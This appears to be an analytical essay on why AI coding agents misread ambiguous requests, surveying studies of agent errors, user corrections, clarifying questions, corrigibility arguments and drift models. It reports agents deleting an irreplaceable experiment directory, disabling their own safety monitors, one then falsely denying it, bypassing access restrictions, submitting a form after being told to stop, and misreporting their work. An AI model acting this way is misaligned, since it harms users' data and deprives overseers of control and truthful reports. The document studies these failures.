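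Probably few of the mistakes were misreadings, and the study's definition of a mistake excludes some of the most important misreadings. It covers only steps that were wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. "Could we paginate?" is compatible with infinite scroll, so an annotator might have marked every step of that job as correct.

Two Gemini models sorted 6,967 mistakes and put none in the classification's category for guessing a wrong default on an ambiguous instruction instead of asking. They did use "misread the goal", one of 11 categories of reasoning error that together made up 10.8% of all mistakes. A separate share for "misread the goal" wouldn't mean much, because the two models often disagreed about individual categories. The empty category probably reflects the benchmarks more than the agents, because benchmark tasks are supposed to have a definite right outcome, whereas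 ordinary requests often don't.

The study does show that a step is much more likely to be wrong when the step before it was wrong. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repositories and 5.3% on the command line. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. This pattern could come from new errors, from one lasting error that makes several steps in a row wrong, or from a hard part of the task. The Gemini models judged that mistakes later in a run were more often consequences of earlier ones. They classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, and 39% in the last third.

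About 84% of the failed runs in these two groups ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so someone who read only the end of a run would usually have seen nothing wrong.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Feedback that could correct an error doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence in 68 failed runs, and agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 of the others, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent mentioned it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

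In 34 of the study's 95 runs, agents noticed that something had gone wrong and responded, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Wang and colleagues describe a separate run in which an agent in a simulated company had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the office chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each turn without an answer made it less likely that the message had reached Alex, but the agent never treated the silence as evidence.

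Most of these errors were also not misreadings of a request. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, invented facts or results 26%, and misread or forgotten observations 11%. There was no category for misunderstanding the user. The nearest cases are ten runs in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. The team never saw the real question, so an agent that checked its answer against the manager's brief could approve a good solution to the wrong task. Comparing the brief with the original question would have exposed the error, because the user's words were still available. When the user's words are ambiguous, that comparison may not expose a misreading.

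Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have caught each failure:

| Safeguard | Runs it might have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
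| Tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the percentages are opinions about what might have worked. Going back to an earlier point in the run would have been enough in 35 cases. In 56 cases, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault.

Tests rank last in the table, which makes sense if many of the errors were mistaken beliefs that would also be built into the tests. Setting the goals at the start ranks high, but if the agent writes them, it can lock in a misreading, for example by turning "could we paginate?" into "add infinite scroll". The written goal helps if the user reads it before the work begins.

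The figure for independent judges also looks optimistic next to the results from TRAVERSE. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed runs in software repositories, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed runs on the command line, with 32.3%. The models were better at detecting whether a run had failed at all, but they erred in opposite directions. In software repositories, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures.

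A small model that the researchers trained on the human labels did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one command-line benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But the labels mark a step as wrong only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had, so the model may have learned little about misreadings that looked reasonable.

### Checking without new information

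An agent can also review its work without outside feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. They usually noticed after an error message. Wang and colleagues cite earlier reports that a verifier adds little if it has the same information as the agent that did the work. These findings cover mistakes of all kinds, and there is little direct evidence about misreadings.

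A review adds no new observations, but it can still help if the agent has misused the ones it already has. The agent may have overlooked something in its context, as the agents did in most of the 68 runs above. It may also have become too confident. In the earlier example, an agent that at first gave infinite scroll a 40% chance reached 96% by counting its own steps as evidence. A perfect review would return its estimate to 40%.

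The agent could switch to numbered pages, the more likely reading, but it would still be wrong 40% of the time. The request contains no more information, so to reduce that figure the agent needs new information, such as the archive page or an answer from the owner.

Nor does a review help if infinite scroll is the model's usual reading, because the second look then seems to confirm the first.

### Does reality correct aims as well as beliefs?

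Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general argument about what the world can correct in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His argument is about how training shapes AI systems far more capable than people, so it applies only indirectly to an agent in the middle of a task. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. During training, a model with false beliefs predicts badly, and the training process adjusts it. Questions about what the world is like also have close to a single answer, so corrections from many subjects push the model in the same direction.

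Yudkowsky thinks aims are different, because many incompatible aims are each coherent, and an aim can fit every case in training and still diverge from the intended one elsewhere. A model with such an aim doesn't have to predict anything badly, so nothing in training corrects it. His example is evolution, which selected human ancestors only for reproductive success and produced people who fly to the Moon and use contraception. He concludes that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment with what people want.

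Critics reply that training can correct a model's aims as well as its skills. Developers train models on both predictions and human judgements, so behaviour that people dislike lowers a model's score. This feedback can become more detailed as the model improves, as it does for skills. After training, users can still complain about a system that works against them, or stop using it. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the case from evolution and then argues that human evolution isn't a very good analogy for AI development.

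Yudkowsky responds to the point about human judgements by arguing that people make systematic errors when they rate behaviour, and that a system can earn high ratings by fooling them. Others who share his view add that flaws in reasoning tend to hurt performance in many subjects, so a model under pressure to do well in one improves in others. Caring more about people, by contrast, doesn't make a model better at predicting chemistry. The critics seem right that human feedback does correct models, but it can correct only what people notice.

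A misread request is partly a false belief about what someone wants. If an agent wrongly believes that the owner wants infinite scroll, the owner could correct it in one sentence. An agent that is trying to do what the owner wants has no reason to resist that correction, though a system with different aims might. So a misreading doesn't show that the agent has bad values, and Yudkowsky's pessimism about aims doesn't directly apply.

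While the owner is away, though, the misreading works much like a goal, because the agent uses it to choose actions and judge the results. The misreading does imply that the owner will be pleased, but the agent can't test that until the owner comes back, because the server and the browser respond the same way whatever the owner wanted.

In a run that Rahman and colleagues describe, feedback corrected one of an agent's mistakes but did not expose a larger one. The agent assumed it had enough disk space to build a project until it got the message "No space left on device". It then deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The error went away, the build continued, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Everything the agent observed after the deletion suggested that it had done the right thing.

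Training could make such errors rarer in later models. If enough users object to infinite scroll when they asked for pages, developers can use those objections to train a model that interprets the request differently or asks first. But the owner might see more memes appear at the bottom of the screen, accept the work, and discover only a month later that nobody can link to page 3. A developer that counted that acceptance as approval would have trained the next model toward the same misreading.

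## What users and the agent's own doubt correct

The owner of the real meme page objected to infinite scroll by asking, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" No test or error message could have provided this evidence of a misreading, but the agent explained it away. It replied that the page already had infinite-scroll pagination, so "you don't need to manually navigate to the next page."

A user can correct a misreading only if they notice it and say something, and the agent recognizes the remark as an objection. The agent can also start the correction itself by doubting its reading and asking the user.

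### Pushback in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues collected their sessions from 1,639 code repositories whose developers had made their logs public. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used an assistant inside a code editor, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and others used a command-line agent, such as Claude Code. GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, quoting the messages as evidence. In a second pass, it removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 out of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

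The model then sorted the episodes by what had gone wrong. An episode could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
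| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% |
| It ran a malformed command or misused a tool | 2.87% |

The second row comes to about 4,300 misreadings. In 44% of them, the developer's request had left out something important, as "could we paginate?" did. In some, the agent misread what kind of request it was. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and had only asked for an explanation.

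Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no other harm. In 8.44% of episodes, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In one of them, the agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing user accounts.

### Who made the correction

Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. Other problems may also have been solved, because people report a fault more readily than they confirm a repair. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, and 5.52% came when the developer took over the work. The agent corrected itself in the remaining 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

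Agents seem to have done much better with malformed commands, correcting 20.21% unaided. That must be a share of the malformed commands with a visible resolution, which makes it comparable with the 2.99%. The paper describes it as a share of all malformed commands, but there were about 463 of those, and 20.21% of them would be more than 90 self-corrections, when the entire study had 45. The percentage matches 19 self-corrections out of 94 resolved cases. If those are the actual counts, malformed commands account for about two fifths of all self-corrections, and agents corrected themselves in under 2% of the other resolved episodes.

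The contrast fits what error messages can reveal, but neither figure is the chance that an agent will correct an error. An episode enters the data only if a developer complained or corrected the agent. Suppose agents misread 100 requests and catch 40 of the misreadings before anyone sees them. Users object to 30 of the remaining 60 and never notice the rest, so the logs contain 30 episodes. If the agents had caught none and users had objected to 50, the logs would contain 50 episodes. The share of logged misreadings that agents fixed alone would be zero in both cases, even though the agents caught 40 misreadings in the first case and none in the second.

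The study counts a case as misread intent only if the developer visibly pushed back. Its data also leave out developers who quietly rewrote the code or threw it away. So the study is good evidence that many misreadings reach users and that users correct some of them, but it can't show how many misreadings agents catch first or how many nobody catches.

### From one session to the next

A session was more likely to contain at least one episode if the previous session in the same repository had. The probability was 0.519, compared with 0.336 if it had not. All seven kinds of problem tended to recur, malformed commands most strongly.

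A misreading that remains in the code or documentation could produce this pattern. For example, an agent might find the note about "pagination" and reuse the scrolling component. A difficult project or a developer who complains a lot could also produce the pattern. Tang and colleagues didn't trace individual errors from one session to the next, so it's unclear how much of it comes from old misreadings.

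Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Newer agents probably explain part of the drop, but command-line sessions also became more common, and they have fewer episodes per message (0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors). The share of episodes that were misreadings also fell, but this decline disappears when editor and command-line sessions are analysed separately. Misreadings make up a smaller share of episodes on the command line, so the overall share could fall as command-line work grows, even if agents got no better at understanding requests.

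The shares of broken instructions and inaccurate reports grew. Inaccurate reports matter for correcting misreadings because a user who isn't watching every step relies on the agent's account of what it did.

### How closely users watch

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often users step in. The dataset, first released in April 2026 and enlarged by September, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. It isn't independent of the larger count of episodes, since Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of the sessions they studied from its first release.

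In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

A pushback rate of nearly one in two is compatible with 0.05 to 0.13 episodes per message because the two studies counted different things. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection and report of a failure, including a remark that the code still crashes. Tang and colleagues combined messages about the same breakdown into one episode and kept only episodes with good evidence. Much of the pushback must therefore concern bugs and details. Frequent pushback is also compatible with a good outcome, since a model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100 for success.

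These users were watching closely. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, nine in ten lasted under a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A developer who looks at the screen every 20 seconds will catch infinite scroll before anything else depends on it. The data therefore show that users correct agents during short exchanges, but include very little about what happens when an agent works for an hour or so.

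*SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user and found that agents that did better on the tasks also needed less correction. But in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer started with incomplete instructions, inspected the work and revealed the remaining requirements gradually. Even the strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as they did with the full request, although they often recovered most of what the user wanted.

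### Agents that carried on

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described agents that could have stopped to ask but carried on. OpenAI's report covers two coding jobs. In both, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent considered whether it should preserve a safety monitor, then took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it.

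The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had told it earlier not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it treated this as a reason to turn off the alerts. In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't removed it.

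These may not have been honest misreadings. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, though it suggested "benign" over-persistence as one possibility. It was also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Whatever the cause, the second agent's false report took away the user's best chance of noticing the error.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it couldn't finish the task as given. In another case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The agent understood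 the instruction but wrongly expected another confirmation page, so it submitted the form several times.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every doubt would be exhausting to use. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the misreading is and how much work the answer affects.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent has misread the request, $c$ the time a question costs the user, $d$ the time it takes to redo one step, and $k$ the number of steps that depend on the answer. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected cost is $q \times d \times k$. A question that settles the matter costs $c$, so it pays when

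$$k > \frac{c}{q\,d}$$

Suppose the chance of a misreading is 0.2, a question takes 2 minutes, and each step takes 3 minutes to redo. The threshold is then $2 / (0.2 \times 3) \approx 3.3$, so asking saves time on average when four or more steps depend on the answer. It is clearly worth asking whether the user wants numbered pages or infinite scroll, since most of the job depends on that choice, but not what colour the loading animation should be.

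The result is sensitive to $q$, and an agent must rely on its own estimate of it. In the earlier example of a model that counts its own steps as evidence, the estimated chance of a misreading fell from 60% to 4% in five steps.

| Agent's estimate of a misreading | Dependent steps needed before asking pays |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 4% | 17 |
| 1% | 67 |

At the start, a question would be worthwhile even if only two steps depended on the answer. Five steps later, the agent would ask only if 17 steps did. It becomes less willing to ask as more of its work depends on the guess, so the best time to ask is usually before the work starts.

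The formula also assumes that every step can be redone. If the agent might delete accounts that the user meant to archive, and rebuilding them would take 500 minutes, a two-minute question is worth asking even if the chance of a misreading is only one in 250.

If the user is away for an hour and the agent sits idle, a question takes up 62 minutes instead of 2. At $q = 0.2$, more than a hundred steps would then have to depend on the answer for asking to be worthwhile. The agent can avoid most of this delay by leaving the question for the user and working on something that doesn't depend on the answer.

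When the user is present, an agent can make a quick attempt instead of asking a question. If it can put infinite scroll on the screen in 20 seconds, the user can reject it in about the time it would take to answer. Since most turns are this short, it might be reasonable for Claude Code to ask in only 3% of turns. Asking so rarely would waste much more work if the agent misread the request in a job that runs for an hour before anyone looks.

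### How well agents ask

The calculation so far assumes that the agent asks the right question. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested this assumption with the Drift-Bench++ benchmark. (This isn't the Zhang team that tested users who change their minds.) They took existing tasks in online shopping, retail customer service and airline customer service, each with a known goal, and altered the user's request so that it no longer conveyed the goal properly, for instance by omitting a requirement or including a false belief. Two language models had to agree on what had changed, and the researchers ran the original and altered versions to confirm that the change affected the outcome when it was supposed to.

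The simulated user had limited patience. Each question used up some of it, and a rejected proposal used up more. When it ran out, the agent had to act on what it knew. The user's goal could also change without notice during the conversation, sometimes because a question had made the user reconsider.

The table shows results for agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the agent that simply asked questions, the last two columns give the share of its questions that addressed a requirement it was still missing and the share of the hidden requirements it recovered.

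| Task | Success without asking | Success with simple asking | Success with the "self-evolving" agent | Questions on target | Hidden requirements recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.4% | 58.6% | 42.2% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 47.8% | 37.3% |

The self-evolving agent, which adapts its approach from one task to the next, was among the strongest in all three settings, but it still failed more than a quarter of the retail tasks and about two fifths of the tasks in the other two settings.

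Asking helped least in shopping, where nearly two thirds of the questions were off target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gains in customer service to errors having greater consequences there, because those agents change orders and bookings. Better questions could also be part of the reason, since more of them were on target in customer service. One more elaborate method, which kept a graph of its beliefs about the user, succeeded 45.6% of the time in shopping, which was worse than not asking. Its questions were also off target more often than those of any other method tested there.

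If only 36% of questions address the actual misreading and the rest don't help, the threshold for asking in the original example rises from 3.3 dependent steps to 9.3.

Agents sometimes succeeded without finding out everything the user wanted. In shopping, the agent that simply asked succeeded in 31.4% of tasks without drawing out all the hidden requirements, and in 19.2% after drawing them out. In retail service, an agent that never asked still recovered 36.9% of the hidden requirements, presumably from users' reactions to its proposals. The agent that asked recovered only slightly more but succeeded far more often, so asking evidently has effects that the share of requirements recovered doesn't measure.

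The researchers also looked at 16,596 sessions from an unnamed commercial agent platform. Two judges compared the requests with the platform's record of what each user intended. Among the sessions on which the judges agreed, 23.7% contained some mismatch, and those sessions took more tool calls and got lower ratings. This count could include misreadings that users let pass, since it doesn't depend on complaints, but it assumes the platform recorded the users' intentions correctly.

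### Would a helpful agent seek correction?

Even an agent that asked better questions would ask them only when it had doubts. In 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an argument that suggests a well-meaning agent would look for its errors without much prompting. He was writing about the preferences of advanced AI systems and the successors they might help build. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the central passage of his argument and then questions it.

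An AI system with a slightly distorted picture of what its overseer wants may adopt that picture as its own goal. If it then helps design a successor, it will pass the distortion on, and further errors may arise. A second system might start with a similar distortion but want whatever the overseer actually wants. Christiano calls this kind of system corrigible. It doesn't know exactly what the overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate picture, so it helps correct the error in the next version.

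If this works, small errors shrink from one version to the next, and the developers only have to get close enough at the start. Christiano described the range of acceptable starting points as a broad basin of attraction. A system could start in that range without knowing its overseer's values in detail. It could predict that people don't want it to lie to them, and that they want it to switch off when they press the off button, even if it was wrong about much else.

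Critics object that a system can correct only what it can recognise as an error. One reply to *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* defends the idea but concedes part of this objection. It describes a system that looks for mistakes using its "current best guess" about what counts as one. If the guess is good enough, the system removes mistakes faster than it introduces them, but any kind of mistake the guess is wrong about survives every round. For example, a system with ten flaws might be able to recognise seven of them and remove half of the remaining recognisable flaws in each round. It would have 6.5 flaws on average after one round and 4.75 after two, but never fewer than the three it can't recognise.

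Some critics think the dangerous flaws are the ones that can't be recognised. They argue that testing and repair remove the problems that appear under test but leave those that appear only when conditions change, such as when a system begins to redesign itself. The system may sincerely want to warn its developers, but it has to guess about those conditions just as they do. The critics compare this to testing a ship on a lake, where the builders can easily find and fix each leak but can't learn how the hull will behave in an ocean storm after ten years of rust.

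*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* adds that the overseer's preferences may be distorted, for instance because the overseer is unwilling to hear arguments against them. A system that defers to such an overseer will preserve the distortion.

Defenders answer the first objection by arguing that a good reasoner that keeps finding evidence it can't explain should start looking for explanations it hadn't considered, so its idea of what counts as a mistake can change. They also expect some problems to appear gradually enough for the system to report them. Critics accept that this can happen but expect many of the important changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. The disagreement is partly about whether a flaw produces surprising evidence in time, and no general argument can settle that.

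A misread request is much easier to correct than the errors in Christiano's case, because the owner of the meme page knows what "paginate" meant, whereas an overseer might be mistaken about their own values. But Christiano's argument relies on a series of versions, each of which can fix the last, and an agent halfway through a job has only one run.

### One reading or several

The argument does carry over to a single task if the agent keeps more than one reading open. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner meant numbered pages. If it wants to help, it has a good reason to ask, because it can see that it might otherwise waste a lot of work.

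Now suppose the agent has settled on infinite scroll and has no other reading in mind. It may be just as willing to accept correction, but it puts the chance of a misreading at zero, so it sees no reason to ask, however much later work depends on that reading. Telling it to "ask if unsure" won't help, because it isn't unsure.

The difference also affects what happens when the user objects. The question "how do i navigate to the next page!?" might be ten times as likely from someone who wanted numbered pages as from someone who wanted infinite scroll. If the agent had still given numbered pages a 4% chance, the question would raise it to 29%, enough to make the agent check before doing much more work. An agent that had given them no chance would treat the question as a request for help with scrolling. The real agent treated it that way, although the log doesn't show whether it had ever considered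 numbered pages.

A user has to be blunter to correct an agent in that state, for example by saying "I wanted page numbers, remove the scrolling." A polite question or a mild complaint may not be enough. Users can't always tell which state the agent is in, because it can sound equally confident in either.

However, an agent can state its reading before it builds even when it has no doubts. It could write, "New memes will load as visitors scroll, and there will be no page numbers." The owner could read that in a few seconds and learn the consequence that matters. The real agent came fairly close when it announced that it would add pagination and make the page "scrollable", but it went ahead with the work in the same turn, so the owner had no chance to object first. Even if the owner had been at lunch, a sentence like that would have been waiting on the screen, and it would have been quicker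 to check than the finished page.

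## Whether drift wanders, grows steadily or levels off

If the owner of the meme page stays at lunch and the agent doesn't ask anything, the work can still move further from what the owner meant. The agent might add an unwanted feature at one step and drop a wanted one at the next, or it might only ever add. One equation covers both possibilities:

$$d_{t+1} = k\,d_t + b + s\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the deviation after step $t$, or how far the agent's behaviour is from what the user meant. It can be positive or negative. On the meme page, a positive number could mean more features than the owner wanted, and a negative number fewer. The number $k$ is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step, and $b$ is a constant push in one direction, which might come from the model's defaults. $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise at each step, with a mean of zero and a standard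 deviation of 1, so $s$ sets the size of the noise.

### Four kinds of drift

If $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, the deviation follows a random walk, in which the agent keeps all its existing deviation and each step adds an independent random amount. The variances of these amounts add up, so the variance after $t$ steps is $s^2t$ and the typical deviation is $s\sqrt{t}$. With $s = 1$, the typical deviation is 10 after 100 steps and only 20 after 400, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

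If $k = 1$ and there is a push, the average deviation grows steadily and equals $bt$. On a long enough task, even a weak push outweighs the noise. A push of $b = 0.1$ is hard to notice at any one step because the noise is ten times as large, but after 100 steps each has contributed 10. After 400, the push has contributed 40 and the noise 20.

If $k$ is between 0 and 1, some of the deviation disappears at every step. This is a restoring force, an influence that pushes behaviour back toward a fixed point, more strongly the further it has moved. The average deviation $m$ stops changing when $m = km + b$, which gives

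$$m = \frac{b}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the average deviation settles at 1, where each step removes a tenth of the deviation and the push adds 0.1 back. Single runs typically vary around that average by about 2.3.

If $k$ is above 1, the deviation grows faster and faster, as might happen if an agent's mistakes led to larger ones. The table shows the average deviation for a push of 0.1.

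| $k$ | Step 8 | Step 100 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.01 | 0.83 | 17 | 525 |

A misreading at the start of the task makes $d_0$ nonzero. If $k = 0.9$, about a tenth of that initial deviation remains after 22 steps. If $k = 1$, all of it remains however long the task is, and if $k$ is above 1, it grows. Whether the further drift has a direction depends on $b$ and $s$.

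Drift that levels off can still be large. It levels off at 1 when $k = 0.9$, but at 10 when $k = 0.99$ and 100 when $k = 0.999$. The restoring force also pulls toward that level rather than toward what the user meant, so an agent that starts with exactly the right reading will on average drift away from it.

### Evidence for levelling off

The main evidence for a stable level comes from October 2025. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argued against the common view that drift keeps accumulating as a conversation gets longer. They compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, and measured the difference at each turn by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

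$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model assigns to $y$ as the next token, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability that GPT-4.1 assigns to it. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token. It rises when the tested model assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under GPT-4.1.

In one task, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, always as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user also asked for things that conflicted with these rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The other task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with a shop or an airline.

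Divergence went up and down in both tasks but didn't keep rising. To estimate where it settles, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + c\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

The change is zero on average when $D_t = -a/c$, which they took as the stable level. They read a negative slope $c$ as a sign of a restoring force. In terms of the first equation, $k = 1 + c$. The fitted values, apparently from the rewriting task, were as follows:

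| Model | Reminders | Slope $c$ | Implied $k$ | Fitted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The reminders, which restated the goal at two fixed turns, lowered the fitted level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. The level for the 70B model rose slightly, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent. In the customer service conversations, reminders reduced the average divergence of all three tested models by 6–12%. OpenAI's o1, used as a judge, rated the models' replies 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 with reminders, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 without them.

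The benefit of reminders fits the earlier experiments with restated requests and rules. As in those experiments, whoever wrote the reminders knew the goal.

### What a negative slope can show

A negative slope can appear without any restoring force. Suppose somebody rolls a die on every turn. Each roll is independent of the last, so the next roll is lower on average after a six and higher after a one. A line fitted to the changes against the current roll has a slope of −1 and a "stable level" of 3.5.

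Three of the six fitted slopes are close to −1, so the divergence on one turn gave almost no information about the divergence on the next. The measure may mostly reflect how awkward each turn's request was, which could hide a slow drift. The last row of the table, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, has $k = -1.44$. Each deviation from the fitted level therefore leads to a larger one on the other side, so the equation has no stable level.

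Each line was also probably fitted to only seven points, the changes in an eight-turn run, because the paper's rank correlations are all values that exactly seven points can produce. With so few points, a fitted line tends to slope downward even for a random walk, typically by about 0.5. Dongre and colleagues found that the slopes stayed negative when they resampled the conversations, but resampling doesn't remove this bias.

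Eight turns are also too few to tell levelling off from growth. In the table above, the average deviations at step 8 are 0.77, 0.80 and 0.83 for $k$ of 0.99, 1 and 1.01, while noise typically shifts a single run by about 2.8. It would take roughly 20,000 runs of each to reliably distinguish $k = 0.99$ from $k = 1.01$. By step 400, a hundred runs of each would be more than enough.

Some processes take longer than eight turns to settle. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model transformed a short text 50 times in a row, each time working from its previous output. In preliminary runs, one kind of loop settled after 20 to 30 rounds and another showed no sign of settling. Both used the same model, so whether behaviour levels off can depend on the task.

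### Measuring one turn or the whole job

Running the same experiment for longer would still not measure how far the conversation had moved from what the user wanted. The reference model, GPT-4.1, saw the user's goal, but it also saw the same conversation as the tested model, including the tested model's earlier replies. The divergence therefore measures how differently the two models would continue that conversation.

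The divergence measure is least informative about a misreading that both models would accept. Suppose both models receive the meme page job at step 100, with its request and all the work on infinite scroll. Both might well continue with infinite scroll, and their divergence would then be close to zero even though the owner wanted numbered pages.

Even a constant disagreement can add up. If the tested model adds one unwanted feature per turn that GPT-4.1 would have left out, the divergence may stay level while the page gets steadily further from the request. The divergence per turn then behaves like the push $b$, and the deviation of the finished work is the sum over all turns. Similarly, in the imitation-learning bounds, a constant error rate led to a loss that grew with the length of the task.

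In τ-bench, the tested models played the customer, while the customer service agent's replies stayed the same for every model. In one example of drift, the simulated customer gave its date of birth against its instructions. This setup tests how well a model keeps to an assigned role in conversation, not how an agent behaves when it edits files, reads error messages and builds on its earlier work.

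The stable level may also be poor. On the judge's scale, 2 means "poorly aligned" and 3 means "partially aligned", so models rated 2.7 to 2.9 were stable at a mediocre standard. In another table, the paper gives ratings above 4 and much lower divergences for the two Llama models, without explaining the difference.

*AMEL* (2026) gave models a history of 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, nine in ten of them the same, and then had them judge a new item. The effect of the history didn't grow with its length, which the author considers consistent with drift reaching a stable level. The histories covered more turns than the rewriting task did, but each verdict concerned a separate item, so no later work built on an early error.

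Drift can reverse while a conversation continues. Serval's repeated reminders, for example, brought a model back to the right count while the wrong numbers were still in its context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that corrected material stays in the context and keeps influencing later replies, so drift can slow down but never reverse during the conversation. That claim is too strong, though models did often perform worse after an old conversation even when the user had restated the request.

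### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A different approach is to run the same task many times and compare the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times per question with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split the error into two parts:

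$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The researchers calculated what share of the total error is variance, and they call this share error-incoherence. A share of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a share near 1 means almost all of its error comes from differences between runs.

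For coding, they used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in software projects, and recorded which tests the agent's final code passed. If the agent passes a particular test in a fraction $p$ of its runs, their formula becomes

$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a test checks for numbered pages on the meme page, and the agent passes it in 30 of 100 runs. The error is 0.7, of which 0.49 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance, so variance makes up 30% of the error. For a single test, variance's share of the error always equals the pass rate.

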